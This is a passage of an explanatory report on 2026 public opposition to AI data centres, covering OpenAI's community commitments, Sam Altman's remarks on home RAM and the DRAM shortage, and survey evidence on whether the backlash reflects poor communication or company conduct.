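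The electricity promises are the easiest to enforce because utilities and regulators already have the power to do it. OpenAI says in *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* that Georgia Public Service Commission rules prevent the project's costs from reaching existing customers. If so, those customers are protected even if OpenAI breaks its word, as long as the commission calculates the costs correctly and doesn't relax the rules. EconoTimes reports that the agreement with Georgia Power also gives the utility a contractual right to cut the campus's supply by up to 1,000 megawatts, nearly a third of the planned total, when demand is high.

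AEP Ohio's 85% minimum payment is part of its tariff, the utility's official list of prices and terms, so it binds a developer such as SB Energy as much as it would bind OpenAI. Tariffs and power contracts don't normally cover noise, hiring or the money for childcare.

A local government can cover those by writing the terms into a zoning approval, a development agreement or a tax deal, and can then refuse permits or go to court if the developer breaks them. OpenAI has not said that its local compacts will take any of these forms. In Effingham County, some people have asked for stricter rules on data centres, according to headlines in the local newspaper. A county ordinance would bind the project even if OpenAI changed its mind or sold the site.

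Residents can also negotiate a community benefits agreement, a contract between a developer and local groups. The groups that sign it can sue to enforce it, which is the main power residents lack under OpenAI's compact. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, has published a template for such an agreement. It would require local people to fill at least 40–50% of jobs, independent auditors to check the developer's performance every year, and penalties to rise with repeated violations. The developer would also have to return public subsidies.

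Suppose that OpenAI forecasts 1,000 permanent jobs at a campus and its yearly report shows 400. Under the commitments it has announced, residents would learn of the shortfall and could complain to the local contact, but OpenAI would owe no penalty and have no deadline to fix it. If the county had tied a tax break to the forecast, it could demand some of the money back. In either case, voters and officials could consider the report when OpenAI next asked for a permit, and a company that plans to sell shares to the public has reason to avoid a record of broken promises. This pressure is strongest before a campus is built, because a county has much less to withhold once a $20 billion data centre is running.

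Effingham Herald's *OpenAI CFO* reported that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told a local audience much the same in October. She said that "trust is earned over long periods of time" and that residents' trust would depend on whether the company followed through.

### What OpenAI wants from government

OpenAI argues that voluntary commitments are not enough. In the blueprint, it asks for laws and rules that would apply to every developer, and some of these would fill the gaps in its own compact.

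According to EconoTimes, OpenAI wants Congress to speed up transmission upgrades and to restore and expand tax incentives for clean electricity. It asks state utility commissions to require financial assurances from large electricity customers. It also proposes easier grid connections for campuses that can safely reduce their power use when supplies are short. Where governments offer tax incentives, OpenAI says the terms should be public and measurable, and governments should be able to recover the money from developers that fall short. It also wants limits on NDAs and public reporting on water, energy, noise and hiring across the industry.

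These proposals would help residents of places like Saline and Pike County because the rules would apply no matter who owned the building. They would also help OpenAI, since faster transmission and easier connections would remove its biggest practical obstacle, the shortage of power, and common rules would stop rivals from undercutting it by promising less. OpenAI's benefit is no reason to reject them, but lawmakers should make sure the protections arrive along with the faster connections. OpenAI can show it means what it says by supporting actual bills on assurances and NDAs, including in states where it already has the permits it needs.

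### Similar pledges by other companies

Paying for power is now a standard promise in the industry. Microsoft made it shortly before OpenAI did in January, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says It Will Pay for Energy Upgrades at Stargate Sites* (2026) noted that many details of both plans were unclear. Microsoft also said it would not ask local governments to lower its property taxes. OpenAI's November list does not include that promise. Microsoft's commitments apply to the data centres it builds for OpenAI, so they protect some communities that the compact leaves out.

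Google pledged on the same day as OpenAI to cover the electricity costs and grid upgrades for a $17 billion data centre in Wyoming, Deutscher reported. Anthropic had made a similar commitment in February and went further by promising to estimate and cover the price increases its demand causes until new power supplies are ready. That addresses the $24 million a day in the example above. In March, Amazon and Meta joined Google, Microsoft and OpenAI in signing a White House pledge, also voluntary, to pay for the power and grid equipment their data centres need.

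### The timing and the new name

OpenAI says it was working on the compact before the election. Seetharaman (2026) reported in *OpenAI kicks off charm offensive to change voters’ view of data centers* that the policies had been in preparation since August, and there is good evidence for this. On 7 August, OpenAI (2026) wrote to Texas governor Greg Abbott, who was then seeking re-election, offering to pay its way, save water, manage noise and share information about its projects. It made its Ohio pledges ten days later. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported on OpenAI's post-election policy plans in *Behind the Curtain* two days before the vote.

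The release was still plainly a response to the result. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that day that voters had made their concerns clear and that "we need to listen and respond with concrete action". Just before the election, he had taken a harder line in a memo covered by Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI’s policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028*. He warned that a moratorium on data centres could become "the 2028 version of the 2002 vote to go to war in Iraq", meaning a popular position that politicians would later regret.

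Curi (2026), in *Tech giants turn to cash, concessions for AI rebrand*, described the whole industry as scrambling after the vote. Gioino (2026), in *The midterms didn’t stop the AI buildout. They simply repriced it*, treated the pledges as part of a higher price for building, which seems fair. OpenAI had most of the ideas for its pledges by August, but the election made it harder to offer communities less.

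*OpenAI wants to rebrand data centers as 'compute campuses'* (Hale, 2026) reported the new name the day before the vote, and OpenAI had been writing about "Stargate campuses" and "AI campuses" since January. OpenAI argues that "campus" reflects the sites' wider economic role, because regular hardware upgrades create steady work for skilled staff and local suppliers.

"A campus implies a university, not a warehouse," said Allen Adamson, a brand strategist whom Sataua interviewed. He thought a new name works best after the product has improved. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, expected the term to confuse residents at first but not to change their minds. They would still see "a big ugly thing in my neighborhood" that uses water and raises their energy costs.

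## Was Altman right about memory sitting idle in home computers?

Altman was right that people would need less memory if they shared it, but the saving is probably much smaller than his unsourced figure of 5% suggests. His argument also doesn't settle who should get memory while it is scarce, because the AI companies buying so much of it don't use it for the work people do on their own computers.

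The memory in question is RAM, which holds whatever a computer is working on. Most RAM consists of DRAM chips, which lose their contents when the power goes off, according to Contrary Research. A computer with too little RAM slows down badly or can't run some programs, so buyers can't easily do without it.

### From the podcast to Semafor

Altman made the remark on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe. Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026) dates the episode to Thursday 29 October. Altman said that "from a global allocation perspective" it was "quite terrible" for everybody to own some of "the world's limited supply" of DRAM when the chips were "sitting in their own computer" and in use 5% of the time. With supply so tight, he said, "you want maximum utilization" in the cloud, meaning data centres. He also argued that free AI models running on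 people's own machines would not remove the need for data centres, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Calls for Fuller Cloud Memory Use as DRAM Supply Tightens* (2026).

The headlines were blunter. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO says it's 'quite terrible' for your PC to have RAM* omitted the shortage from its title, though his argument depended on it. GamesRadar+'s opinion article *If Sam Altman thinks gaming PCs only use RAM 5% of the time* said that he had called the existence of gaming RAM terrible and wanted more memory for training AI, but he said neither in the passage it quoted.

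Elon Musk joined in on X, which he owns, writing that people "deserve to have their RAM too!" According to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk mocks OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's claim that PCs having RAM*, he also posted a film still in which a German officer in the Second World War seems to be hunting for people who hide sticks of DRAM. Musk's AI company needs the same scarce chips. An engineer wrote a tool that emails Altman about the unused memory in the user's PC.

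By 4 November, the day after the midterms, Altman had changed his display name on X to "Ram Altman" and posted a correction. "I actually do want the world to have tons of memory," he wrote, adding that people should put as much of it as they want in their computers. TechRadar's *Sam Altman backpedals and says 'I want you to have so much RAM'* reported that he complained people had taken the podcast remark out of context. Amprazis (2026) reported in *Τρέχει να τα μαζέψει ο Altman*, for a Greek technology site, that Altman also wrote that people should always have control of the future. Nearly two weeks later, he told the Semafor audience that losing "all agency and control" would be a terrible bargain.

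Altman returned to the subject at Semafor on 16 November. He said everybody should "be able to buy a lot of RAM for their own computer" and that "home tinkering is great". He repeated that people had misinterpreted him, but said of his original comment that "there is a true part of it". GamesRadar+ reported that he thought the best use of memory in a shortage would be to share it and keep it working all the time, instead of leaving it switched off in somebody's device.

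His complaint is fair as far as the headlines go. He had not said that home computers should have no RAM, and he had tied the remark to a shortage. But he did compare memory at home with memory in the cloud and prefer the cloud, and he defended that comparison at Semafor. There he added two qualifications that are missing from the podcast passage: people might have other reasons to keep memory at home, such as running AI there, and "optimal use of this limited supply maybe is not the reason" to decide the matter.

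### Why memory is short

Samsung and SK hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of the world's DRAM. They make the chips on slices of silicon called wafers, and each factory can process a limited number of wafers a month. It can turn them into DDR5, the standard memory for new PCs and servers, or into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM chips placed beside an AI processor to feed it data quickly.

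Micron said in 2024 that making HBM took about three times as many wafers as making the same amount of DDR5. Suppose a factory uses 100 wafers to make DDR5 and gets three units from each. If it switches ten of those wafers to HBM and gets one unit from each, it loses 30 units of DDR5 and gains 10 units of HBM, so its total output falls from 300 units to 280.

The market research firm IDC (2025) blamed the shortage partly on this kind of shift. The big manufacturers had moved production to HBM and high-capacity DDR5 for data centres, which earn them more, instead of making more memory for phones and PCs. Contrary Research adds that in November 2025 Samsung announced plans to move some production from NAND, the chips used for storage, to DRAM. This move helps with the DRAM shortage but makes the NAND shortage worse.

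Server demand for ordinary DDR5 matters as well. When Nvidia opened talks on its 2026 supply of HBM in May 2025, buyers could still negotiate lower prices than the year before, according to I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*, which draws on the research firm TrendForce. In the third quarter, companies installed more AI servers than expected, and the big cloud companies began to stock up on DDR5. By the end of the year, server DDR5 was approaching HBM in profitability, which gave manufacturers a good reason to make more DDR5 for servers rather than for home computers.

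Contract prices for conventional DRAM, which large buyers such as PC makers pay, rose 45–50% in the last quarter of 2025, according to I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*. Evertiq's *DRAMpocalypse* (2026) reported that TrendForce had raised its forecast for the first quarter of 2026 from a further 55–60% increase to 90–95%. If the higher forecast was right, prices almost tripled in six months.

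By July, DRAMeXchange's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) was forecasting a smaller increase of 13–18% for the third quarter, partly because PC and phone makers were reaching the limit of what they could afford. The increase still came on top of record prices.

Shoppers saw the change within weeks. In *Sam Altman's Dirty DRAM Deal*, Tom, who runs the hardware channel Moore's Law Is Dead, describes ordering a 32-gigabyte (GB) DDR5 kit in early November 2025. Three weeks later the same kit was listed at $330, up 156%, which implies an earlier price of about $129. One kit at one shop can't represent the whole market, but the increase is consistent with the contract prices.

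Micron closed Crucial, its 29-year-old consumer memory brand, in December 2025. White (2026) recalls in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says its "terrible to have everybody have a…"* that Micron called the needs of AI data centres "essential" compared with consumer use. So people who upgrade their own PCs had faced higher prices and the loss of a major brand for ten months before Altman spoke.

### How much memory OpenAI wants

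Altman had a part in this. In October 2025 he signed letters of intent in Seoul with Samsung and SK hynix for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme. OpenAI announced that the two companies planned to increase production, targeting 900,000 DRAM wafers a month. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, reported that both companies confirmed the figure. Tom's Hardware put that volume at around 40% of world output, which implies a world total of about 2.25 million wafers a month.

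Those numbers are an ambition, because a letter of intent doesn't oblige anybody to buy or deliver anything. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Locked Up 40% of Global RAM With No Obligation to Buy* makes this point, but despite its title, a non-binding letter can't really lock up supply. Some of the 900,000 wafers were also to come from new production, so not all of them would be taken from existing customers.

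The letters may still have raised prices by frightening other buyers. A PC maker that expects 40% of the supply to disappear has good reason to order early, and if enough companies do that, they create a shortage before OpenAI has taken any wafers. The Deep Dive notes that contract prices surged after the announcement. But TrendForce says the market turned in the previous quarter, so OpenAI probably worsened a shortage that had already begun.

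OpenAI also gets memory indirectly, because Nvidia's AI processors come with HBM attached. In March 2026 OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said memory was now the obstacle to building more AI infrastructure. "It's been power in the past," he said, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Lightcap Sees Memory Shortage as Bottleneck Risk for AI* (2026). Altman therefore had a large commercial interest in the question he discussed on the podcast.

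Collison asked Altman why high prices had not brought more supply. "I think the invisible hand is failing right now," Altman replied. He said memory makers had not forgotten nearly going bankrupt after building too many factories. Their caution is understandable, because a new factory costs billions of dollars and takes years to build, and the demand may have gone by the time it opens. A customer can reduce that risk by promising to pay for the chips whether or not it still wants them, much as Ohio's utility regulator now makes data centres pay for power they request and don't use. OpenAI's letters of October 2025 contained no such promise.

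### When the shortage may end

Few people in the industry expected relief before 2027. In October 2026 Dell, which makes PCs and servers, predicted a severe shortage until 2027, according to a headline on the *Sam Altman* (2026) page of the Hungarian site HardverFokusz. Micron expected substantial shortages to continue into 2027. In July, TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) forecast that the gap between supply and demand would widen in 2027 because memory for AI would take up more wafers, even though all three big manufacturers had new factories on the way.

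Forecasts for later years differ. TechRadar's *'Is Sam Altman going to break into my house and steal my RAM?'* reported that prices could stay high until 2030, while the head of PC maker Acer called it "impossible" for the shortage to last that long. Memory makers know their building plans best, but they benefit when customers expect a long shortage and sign contracts early. SK hynix reported a record profit in October.

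The memory shortage depends largely on how many data centres get built. Morgan Stanley expects 5 gigawatts of American projects to slip from 2028 into 2029, which would delay some of their demand for memory. Altman's long-term answer was to have AI-controlled robots run chip factories and build data centres. He said this would solve the shortage "over a long period of time", so it will not help people who need a laptop next year.

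### How much memory sharing would save

Suppose that 1,000 people each use a unit of memory 5% of the time, at random. On average 50 of them are active at once, but sometimes more are, so a shared pool would need a little over 70 units to have enough for everyone 99.9% of the time. Each unit would then serve about 14 people, compared with the 20 it could serve if their use never overlapped.

Many people also use their computers at the same time of day, playing games or doing homework in the evening. If a quarter of the 1,000 are active at once, the pool needs 250 units, and each unit serves only four people. Average use can still be 5%, because most of the machines are off for the rest of the day.

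People would also need some memory at home to use the pool, because a device that displays work done in a data centre has to run a screen, a network connection and probably a browser. The table assumes that someone who would otherwise own 16 GB keeps 4 GB at home and shares the other 12 GB.

| Share of people active at the busiest time | People served by each shared unit | Memory needed per person, including 4 GB at home |
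|---|---|---|
| 5% (perfect turn-taking) | 20 | 4.6 GB |
| About 7% (random use) | 14 | 4.9 GB |
| 25% | 4 | 7 GB |
| 50% | 2 | 10 GB |

Even if a quarter of people are active at once, sharing cuts the memory each person needs by more than half. So Altman's technical point still holds, though the saving is far less than twentyfold.

His hope of keeping shared memory "working 100% of the time" is less realistic. In the 25% case, the pool needs 250 units for the busiest hour but uses only 50 on average, so four-fifths of it is idle on average. A data centre can fill some of the gap by running work that can wait and by serving people in several time zones, but it still needs spare capacity for surges and breakdowns. Microsoft researchers reported in 2023 that up to 25% of the memory in the company's cloud servers could be unusable because customers had rented all of a server's processors but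 not all of its memory.

Distance limits sharing too. A processor gets data from the RAM beside it in roughly 100 billionths of a second. In that time, light travels about 20 metres through a fibre-optic cable, so no improvement in networks will let a PC use RAM in a distant data centre as if it were its own. The data centre has to do the whole job and send back the result. That works well for email and chatbots, and tolerably for many games if the connection is good. It works much less well for fast competitive games, for recording music, or on an unreliable connection, such as on a train.

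### What the 5% might mean

EconoTimes noted that Altman did not explain how he measured the 5%. If he meant the share of time a computer is in use, 5% is a little over eight hours a week. That is believable for a family PC or a gaming machine, but too low for a computer that somebody works on for 40 hours a week, which is in use about 24% of the time.

The figure makes much less sense as a share of capacity, which is how HardverFokusz summarised it at the top of its article. On a 16 GB computer, 5% is 0.8 GB, but Microsoft requires at least 4 GB to run Windows 11.

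Even the time figure depends on what counts as use. If somebody leaves a half-finished report and 30 browser tabs open during lunch, the memory is still holding all of it, and would lose it if another person took over the chips. Operating systems also fill spare RAM with files that are likely to be needed soon, which makes a computer faster. People who edit video only on Sundays rarely use their extra memory, but they can't do the job without it.

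In the GamesRadar+ opinion article, Duncan Robertson conceded that Altman was probably thinking of inactive or old computers whose memory data centres could use. Data centres would gain little from those computers, because desktop memory modules generally don't fit in servers and nobody can turn them into HBM. Altman's argument makes more sense if it is about where the next wafers should go, but then it affects people about to buy a computer more than those who already have one.

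### Running AI at home

Sharing saves the most memory when the job is running a large AI model. A computer has to hold the model's weights, the numbers set during training, in memory while it answers. If the weights take up 70 GB and each conversation needs another 2 GB, 100 people running the model on their own computers would need 7,200 GB in total. A data centre could load the weights once for all 100 conversations and use 270 GB, about a 27th as much.

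This saving doesn't depend on the 5% figure, because it holds even if all 100 people are busy at once. It is smaller when measured in wafers. If the data centre uses HBM and the home computers use DDR5, the data centre's 270 GB takes as many wafers as 810 GB of DDR5, and the saving falls from about 27 times to about nine. People at home also tend to choose much smaller models, which need less memory but give worse answers. Still, for people who want a very large model, sharing one in a data centre is more efficient than running it at home.

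There are good reasons to run a model at home anyway. The owner's questions never leave the house, which matters when they involve medical records or a client's documents. The model works without an internet connection, and no company can withdraw it, change it or raise the price of using it. The owner can also examine and modify it, which is presumably some of the "home tinkering" Altman praised. Somebody who leaves a model processing files overnight will use the memory far more than 5% of the time.

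OpenAI has itself released a model for this purpose, the smaller of the two gpt-oss models it published in August 2025, which can run on a machine with 16 GB of memory. In October 2022, Altman emailed OpenAI's board to propose releasing a model that could "run locally on consumer hardware". He wanted to do it before a rival did, and thought it would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new projects to raise money. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the email from the court case between Musk and Altman.

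The email shows that Altman saw models on home computers as competition, but not that he wants to keep memory out of people's homes, since his plan would have given them a use for it. HardverFokusz makes a related point about the podcast, that OpenAI's business depends mainly on closed models running in data centres. Cheap home memory makes it easier for people to stop using those models, which benefits them even if much of the memory is idle.

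### Who should get scarce memory

The arithmetic above assumes that the pool serves the same people doing the same work, so even an efficient pool would not settle who gets the memory. When a memory maker moves wafers from PCs to AI servers, a student who can't afford a laptop doesn't get a share of a remote computer in return. The student may get better answers from ChatGPT, which is useful, but ChatGPT won't run the software for a university course.

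How busy a chip is is also a poor measure of how much good it does. Private cars are parked most of the day, but their owners keep them so they can leave when they choose. A memory chip that worked around the clock on advertisements nobody reads would score well on Altman's measure.

Price currently determines who gets memory chips. Cloud companies have accepted higher prices to secure supply, and TrendForce observed that other buyers had to do the same to keep their share. Under this system, nobody has to judge whose work deserves memory, and high prices eventually pay for new factories. But a price reflects how much buyers can spend as well as how much they need the chips, and AI companies, unlike a school replacing its computers, can spend investors' money years before they make a profit.

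It would be reasonable to let AI companies outbid gamers for most new memory during a shortage if they also sign binding contracts that get factories built. Governments could help schools and poorer households buy computers, as many did during the pandemic, without controlling the price of chips. Unlike his remarks on the podcast, Altman's qualification at Semafor that optimal use may not be the deciding reason leaves room for policies like these.

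### Why the remark travelled so far

Osmonbekov's figure that only 8% of opponents live near a data centre helps to explain the reaction. Most people are not affected by the noise or the water use, but memory prices affect anyone who buys a PC, a games console or a phone. White wrote that many consumers could no longer afford them.

Higher memory prices can also cost a household much more than data centres add to its electricity bill. The price of Tom's memory kit rose by about $200 in three weeks. Data centres would take nearly ten years to add $200 to the bill at the $1.70 a month that the Harvard and Pennsylvania researchers estimated, and about 19 months even at the $10.50 a month implied by PJM's capacity costs. Most households don't buy a memory kit every year, and AI isn't the only reason its price rose, but people notice when a price more than doubles between two visits to a shop.

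They also have no local way to object, because no council approves the sale of wafers in Seoul. Voters in Wilmington, by contrast, could overturn a rezoning, and the people of Saline Township at least had a board that could say no.

Altman also spoke of "global allocation", as if the memory in people's computers were part of a common stock that somebody might distribute better, and he headed a company that wanted a large part of it. TechRadar's joke about him breaking into a house to steal RAM exaggerates what he said. But Amprazis judged that most of the public believed AI companies wanted to gather the world's memory into data centres, and that Altman's explanation did not convince people who had watched the interview.

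## Is the anger a failure of explanation or a response to what AI companies do?

The anger is mostly a response to what AI companies do and say they will do. Many Americans already hope for the benefits the companies advertise, and heavy users of AI oppose local data centres almost as often as non-users. Better explanation could still help, especially if residents heard about a project before officials decided on it.

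### What Altman said before Semafor

Altman gave several accounts of AI's unpopularity in 2026. In March, at the investment company BlackRock's infrastructure summit in Washington, his interviewer asked where the United States was most vulnerable in the global AI race. He said, among other things, that American companies might adopt AI too slowly. According to Rev's transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, he said that AI was "not very popular" and that data centres were "getting blamed" for higher electricity prices. He added that almost every company making layoffs blamed AI, "whether or not it really is about AI". Fortune (2026) reported that he also acknowledged a warning from President Trump that AI had a serious public relations problem.

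These remarks suggest that people blame AI for things it didn't cause. Altman had a point about electricity. Data centres are not the main reason American electricity prices have risen since 2020, though they have raised costs sharply on the PJM grid. But in the same talk he gave people reason to worry, saying it was hard in many current jobs "to outwork a GPU", the type of chip that runs AI, and predicting a "painful adjustment" over the next few years.

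He was more sympathetic in April, after an attack on his home. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported federal charges that a 20-year-old man had thrown a firebomb at the house in San Francisco and then tried to set fire to OpenAI's headquarters. Nobody was hurt. Semafor's *Altman links attack to ‘great anxiety’ over AI* (2026) reported that the suspect had recently written about fears that AI would cause human extinction. "The fear and anxiety about AI is justified," Altman wrote in a blog post on the day of the attack. The Decoder reported that he connected the attack with a recent critical profile of him and thought he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives".

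In a podcast with David Senra released on 23 August, Altman said that AI leaders had not done a good job of telling the public about the technology's benefits. But the Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman says AI industry has ‘not done a very good job’* (2026) also quotes him calling some scepticism of rapid change "probably good" for society.

Three days later, Time magazine published the interview in which he said people hate data centres. He added "right now, at least", according to Tangermann's *Data Center Backlash Has Officially Rattled Sam Altman* (2026), so he may have expected the mood to pass. ThePrint's *Sam Altman totally gets it* (2026) reported that he also rejected the "caricature" of himself as a reckless leader who cares only about growth. OpenAI was not slowing down, and its head of computing, Sachin Katti, told Time that "if anything, we should have bought a lot more" computing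 power, as Osmonbekov noted.

In early September, Altman appeared with the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at a G20 gathering in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. He called AI "incredible magic of intelligence in a bottle" and said that the industry would have to build much more infrastructure to keep it affordable. *Tech CEOs want the world to embrace AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that hundreds of people protested outside the hotel. A student complained about polluted air and water. Melisande Timblin, a graduate of the local university, said that developers sell communities "a big lie" about jobs, because most of the work ends once the data centre is built.

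That week, Altman told Bloomberg Television that the industry had done "a terrible job" of communicating and that OpenAI had done badly too. He also said that people "rightly get afraid" when AI leaders may not want them to have more power and autonomy, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Fumbled at Communicating AI Benefits*.

He went further on 15 September at Dreamforce, a conference run by the software company Salesforce. He described a fear that some AI companies could gain too much power, use it to influence the economy and impose their own view of the world. He said the fear was justified, according to *“The world is right to be afraid,” Sam Altman says* (Constantin, 2026).

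Much of what Altman told the Semafor audience in November was familiar. He had said in March that decisions about AI "do not belong to the handful of companies" developing it, and he had twice said in September that people were right to fear losing power. His description of data centres as the physical form of something larger was not new either, as Quiroz-Gutierrez had already called them the most visible manifestation of AI.

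Altman's main addition was to criticise how companies build data centres and deal with the people nearby. In March he had said data centres were getting the blame for high prices. In November, Kitson reported, he accepted that the way they were being built was "not working for people".

### What each explanation predicts

The communication explanation is that people would approve of AI and the data centres it needs if they understood the benefits or felt them in their own lives. There is a reasonable case for it. A data centre burdens one county or one electricity grid, while its benefits are spread across millions of users who never learn which data centre they are using. Most people who oppose data centres have never lived near one, and some overestimate the harm, particularly to the national water supply.

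Altman also argues that more data centres would keep AI cheap, which many people may not have heard. He said in March that if there is too little computing power, the price of AI rises and "it kind of goes to rich people". He compared AI to electricity and water, which people buy on a meter, and said OpenAI wanted to "flood the world with intelligence".

The conduct explanation is that people object to real costs and risks, and to being excluded from decisions. If that is right, an advertising campaign will change little, because it can't lower a bill, move a gas turbine or reopen a decision that a council made in private. Developers could respond to Timblin's complaint in Chapel Hill by describing the jobs more attractively, but most of the jobs would still end when construction did.

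Both explanations can be true of the same person, who may be mistaken about how much water data centres use but right that AI companies are secretive. However, the two explanations lead to different predictions. If poor communication is the main problem, accurate information should improve people's opinions, and people who benefit from AI should object much less to data centres. The public should also rate AI's abilities lower than the people who build it do.

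### Does information change minds?

An experiment would be the best test. A pollster could give a random half of respondents some facts about AI or a data centre, give the other half nothing, and then ask everyone the same question. With 1,000 people in each half, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about four percentage points, so a larger gap would very probably be the effect of the information.

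Research on public opinion about data centres is limited, according to *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of how people discuss them on Reddit.

Some polls come close to an experiment. In Change Research's poll, mentioning AI barely changed voters' answers, but in Politico's January poll, mentioning an extra $5 a month on the energy bill cut support sharply. The Politico result shows that information can change answers, but that information was about a cost. A question that mentioned $5 off the bill would show whether benefits have a similar effect. Even if they do, a company would have to pay the $5 to win the support, so the result would be evidence about what companies do as well as how they explain it.

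Pew's survey showed that the people who had heard most about data centres were not the most favourable towards them. This makes it hard to argue that opponents simply haven't been paying attention. It doesn't prove that a balanced account would turn people against data centres, because news coverage concentrates on disputes.

Closer research on communities suggests that many people have mixed views. *The Infrastructure Divide* describes studies based on interviews, focus groups and site visits, in which communities often accepted that modern life needs data centres but doubted that the local benefits justified the burdens. The paper calls this conditional acceptance. A developer might therefore win people over by meeting their conditions, and communication has a role because residents need to know what they are being offered.

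When residents learn about a project also matters. *The Infrastructure Divide* cites research by Nwebonyi and colleagues on the systems that organisations use to share data. Backlash against these systems was more likely where people felt poorly informed, distrusted the privacy protections or learned too late that businesses were involved. If the same is true of data centres, telling residents early would probably reduce opposition. But developers who use non-disclosure agreements choose to tell residents late, so the delay is a failure of conduct as much as of explanation.

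### Does using AI bring approval?

People who find AI useful tend to think better of it. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), an analysis of survey responses, found that perceived usefulness and personal engagement strongly shaped whether people saw AI as a risk, an opportunity or both. Many respondents were both hopeful and fearful. It is uncertain whether using AI improves people's opinion of it, because people who already like AI are more likely to try it.

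People who approve of AI are not much more likely to accept data centres. Heavy users in the Annenberg survey worried far less about AI than non-users did, but 60% of them opposed a local data centre, a share only slightly lower than among non-users. Even if using AI caused that whole difference and every American became a heavy user, about 60% would still oppose one.

Benefiting more from AI can even make people more worried about it. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) reports a survey of 81,000 users of Claude, the company's chatbot. Those who reported the largest gains in speed were more concerned about AI displacing workers. An accountant who finishes a day's work in two hours learns that the software is useful, but also that the firm may need fewer accountants. Claude users are not typical of the public, but if feeling the benefits of AI reassured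 people, the effect should appear among them.

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes the same mixture of feelings. Users from 159 countries talked to an AI interviewer, and hope and alarm mostly appeared together in the same person. An Israeli lawyer who saved time by using AI to review contracts feared losing the ability to read them without it.

Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, described a similar "dual sentiment" in an interview with Robert Wiblin. She said Americans were willing to use AI for daily chores but had persistent concerns about its effect on society. In October's Ipsos poll, people were also more positive about AI's effect on themselves than on society. Companies can give people more reasons to use AI without addressing their concerns about society.

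### Do Americans underestimate AI?

In August 2026, Anthropic asked its own staff and the public mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in October. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026) gives the sample sizes as 1,334 employees and 10,980 American adults.

The two groups largely agreed on what AI can do now, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the research. They disagreed about how much time AI saves and what it will be able to do by 2030.

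| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |
| Think AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% of workers | over half |
| Average share of their working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% (workers) | 75% |

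The public and the people who build AI agree about today's systems, which is a problem for the view that poor communication explains the hostility. If ignorance of AI caused it, the public should rate these systems much lower than their builders do.

In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. If the industry persuaded the public to share its expectations of AI, people might well become more worried about jobs. This finding compares different people, so changing somebody's mind about AI might not change their view of unemployment to match. Still, it gives the industry little reason to expect that a more impressive account of AI would calm people down.

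Most Americans also don't expect AI to fizzle out. When the researchers put each person's answers about their own work into Anthropic's economic model, the median answer from the public implied that American GDP would grow by 5.4% in 2030, more than twice the usual rate. The median for staff was 17.1%. Few respondents would have named such figures themselves.

Anthropic's staff may be right about the future, since they see new systems early. They also chose to work for an AI company, and many will gain if it succeeds. Zhou describes a second Anthropic report, published the same day, which found that AI agents at the company worked six times as many hours as the human employees and that hiring for entry-level technical jobs had plummeted. A graduate looking for a first job could believe everything in that report and still dislike what it describes.

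Knowledge does seem to make people more enthusiastic about AI. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, based on an August 2024 survey of 5,410 adults and a separate survey of experts, found that the experts were far more positive than the public. But both groups wanted more personal control over AI and worried that regulation would not go far enough. Those two concerns would remain even if everybody knew as much as an expert.

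### What people have gained so far

Americans already know the industry's favourite argument, that AI will help cure diseases. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 people and found that 48% placed curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's among their top three hopes for AI. The next most common hope, helping people with disabilities, reached 36%. Yet 64% feared job losses and 56% feared becoming dependent on AI for thinking. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs* reports that the polling firm YouGov ran the survey online in November and December 2025, before most of the rise in opposition to data centres.

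Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a crisis of trust in August and said that AI must produce a breakthrough, such as curing cancer, to regain the public's trust. This is a more convincing version of the view that the anger is a failure of explanation, because it relies on results instead of advertisements. A cure would matter enormously to patients and might improve AI's reputation, but it would do less for people who object to losing a job or living beside a gas turbine.

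The gains so far are modest for most people. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the accompanying stock-market boom. He called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". If every household's income rose by 0.3%, one with an income of $80,000 would gain about $240 a year. In practice, people who build or supply data centres or own shares in AI companies gain much more, and many households gain nothing they would notice.

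GDP leaves out some benefits, such as a chatbot's free help with homework or a confusing hospital letter. Still, the contrast between small gains today and huge changes ahead may explain much of the unease. *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) called AI "underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory". If most people see it that way, they are being asked to put up with data centre construction now for benefits that are mostly still to come, along with risks that the companies themselves describe as grave.

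### The companies' own warnings

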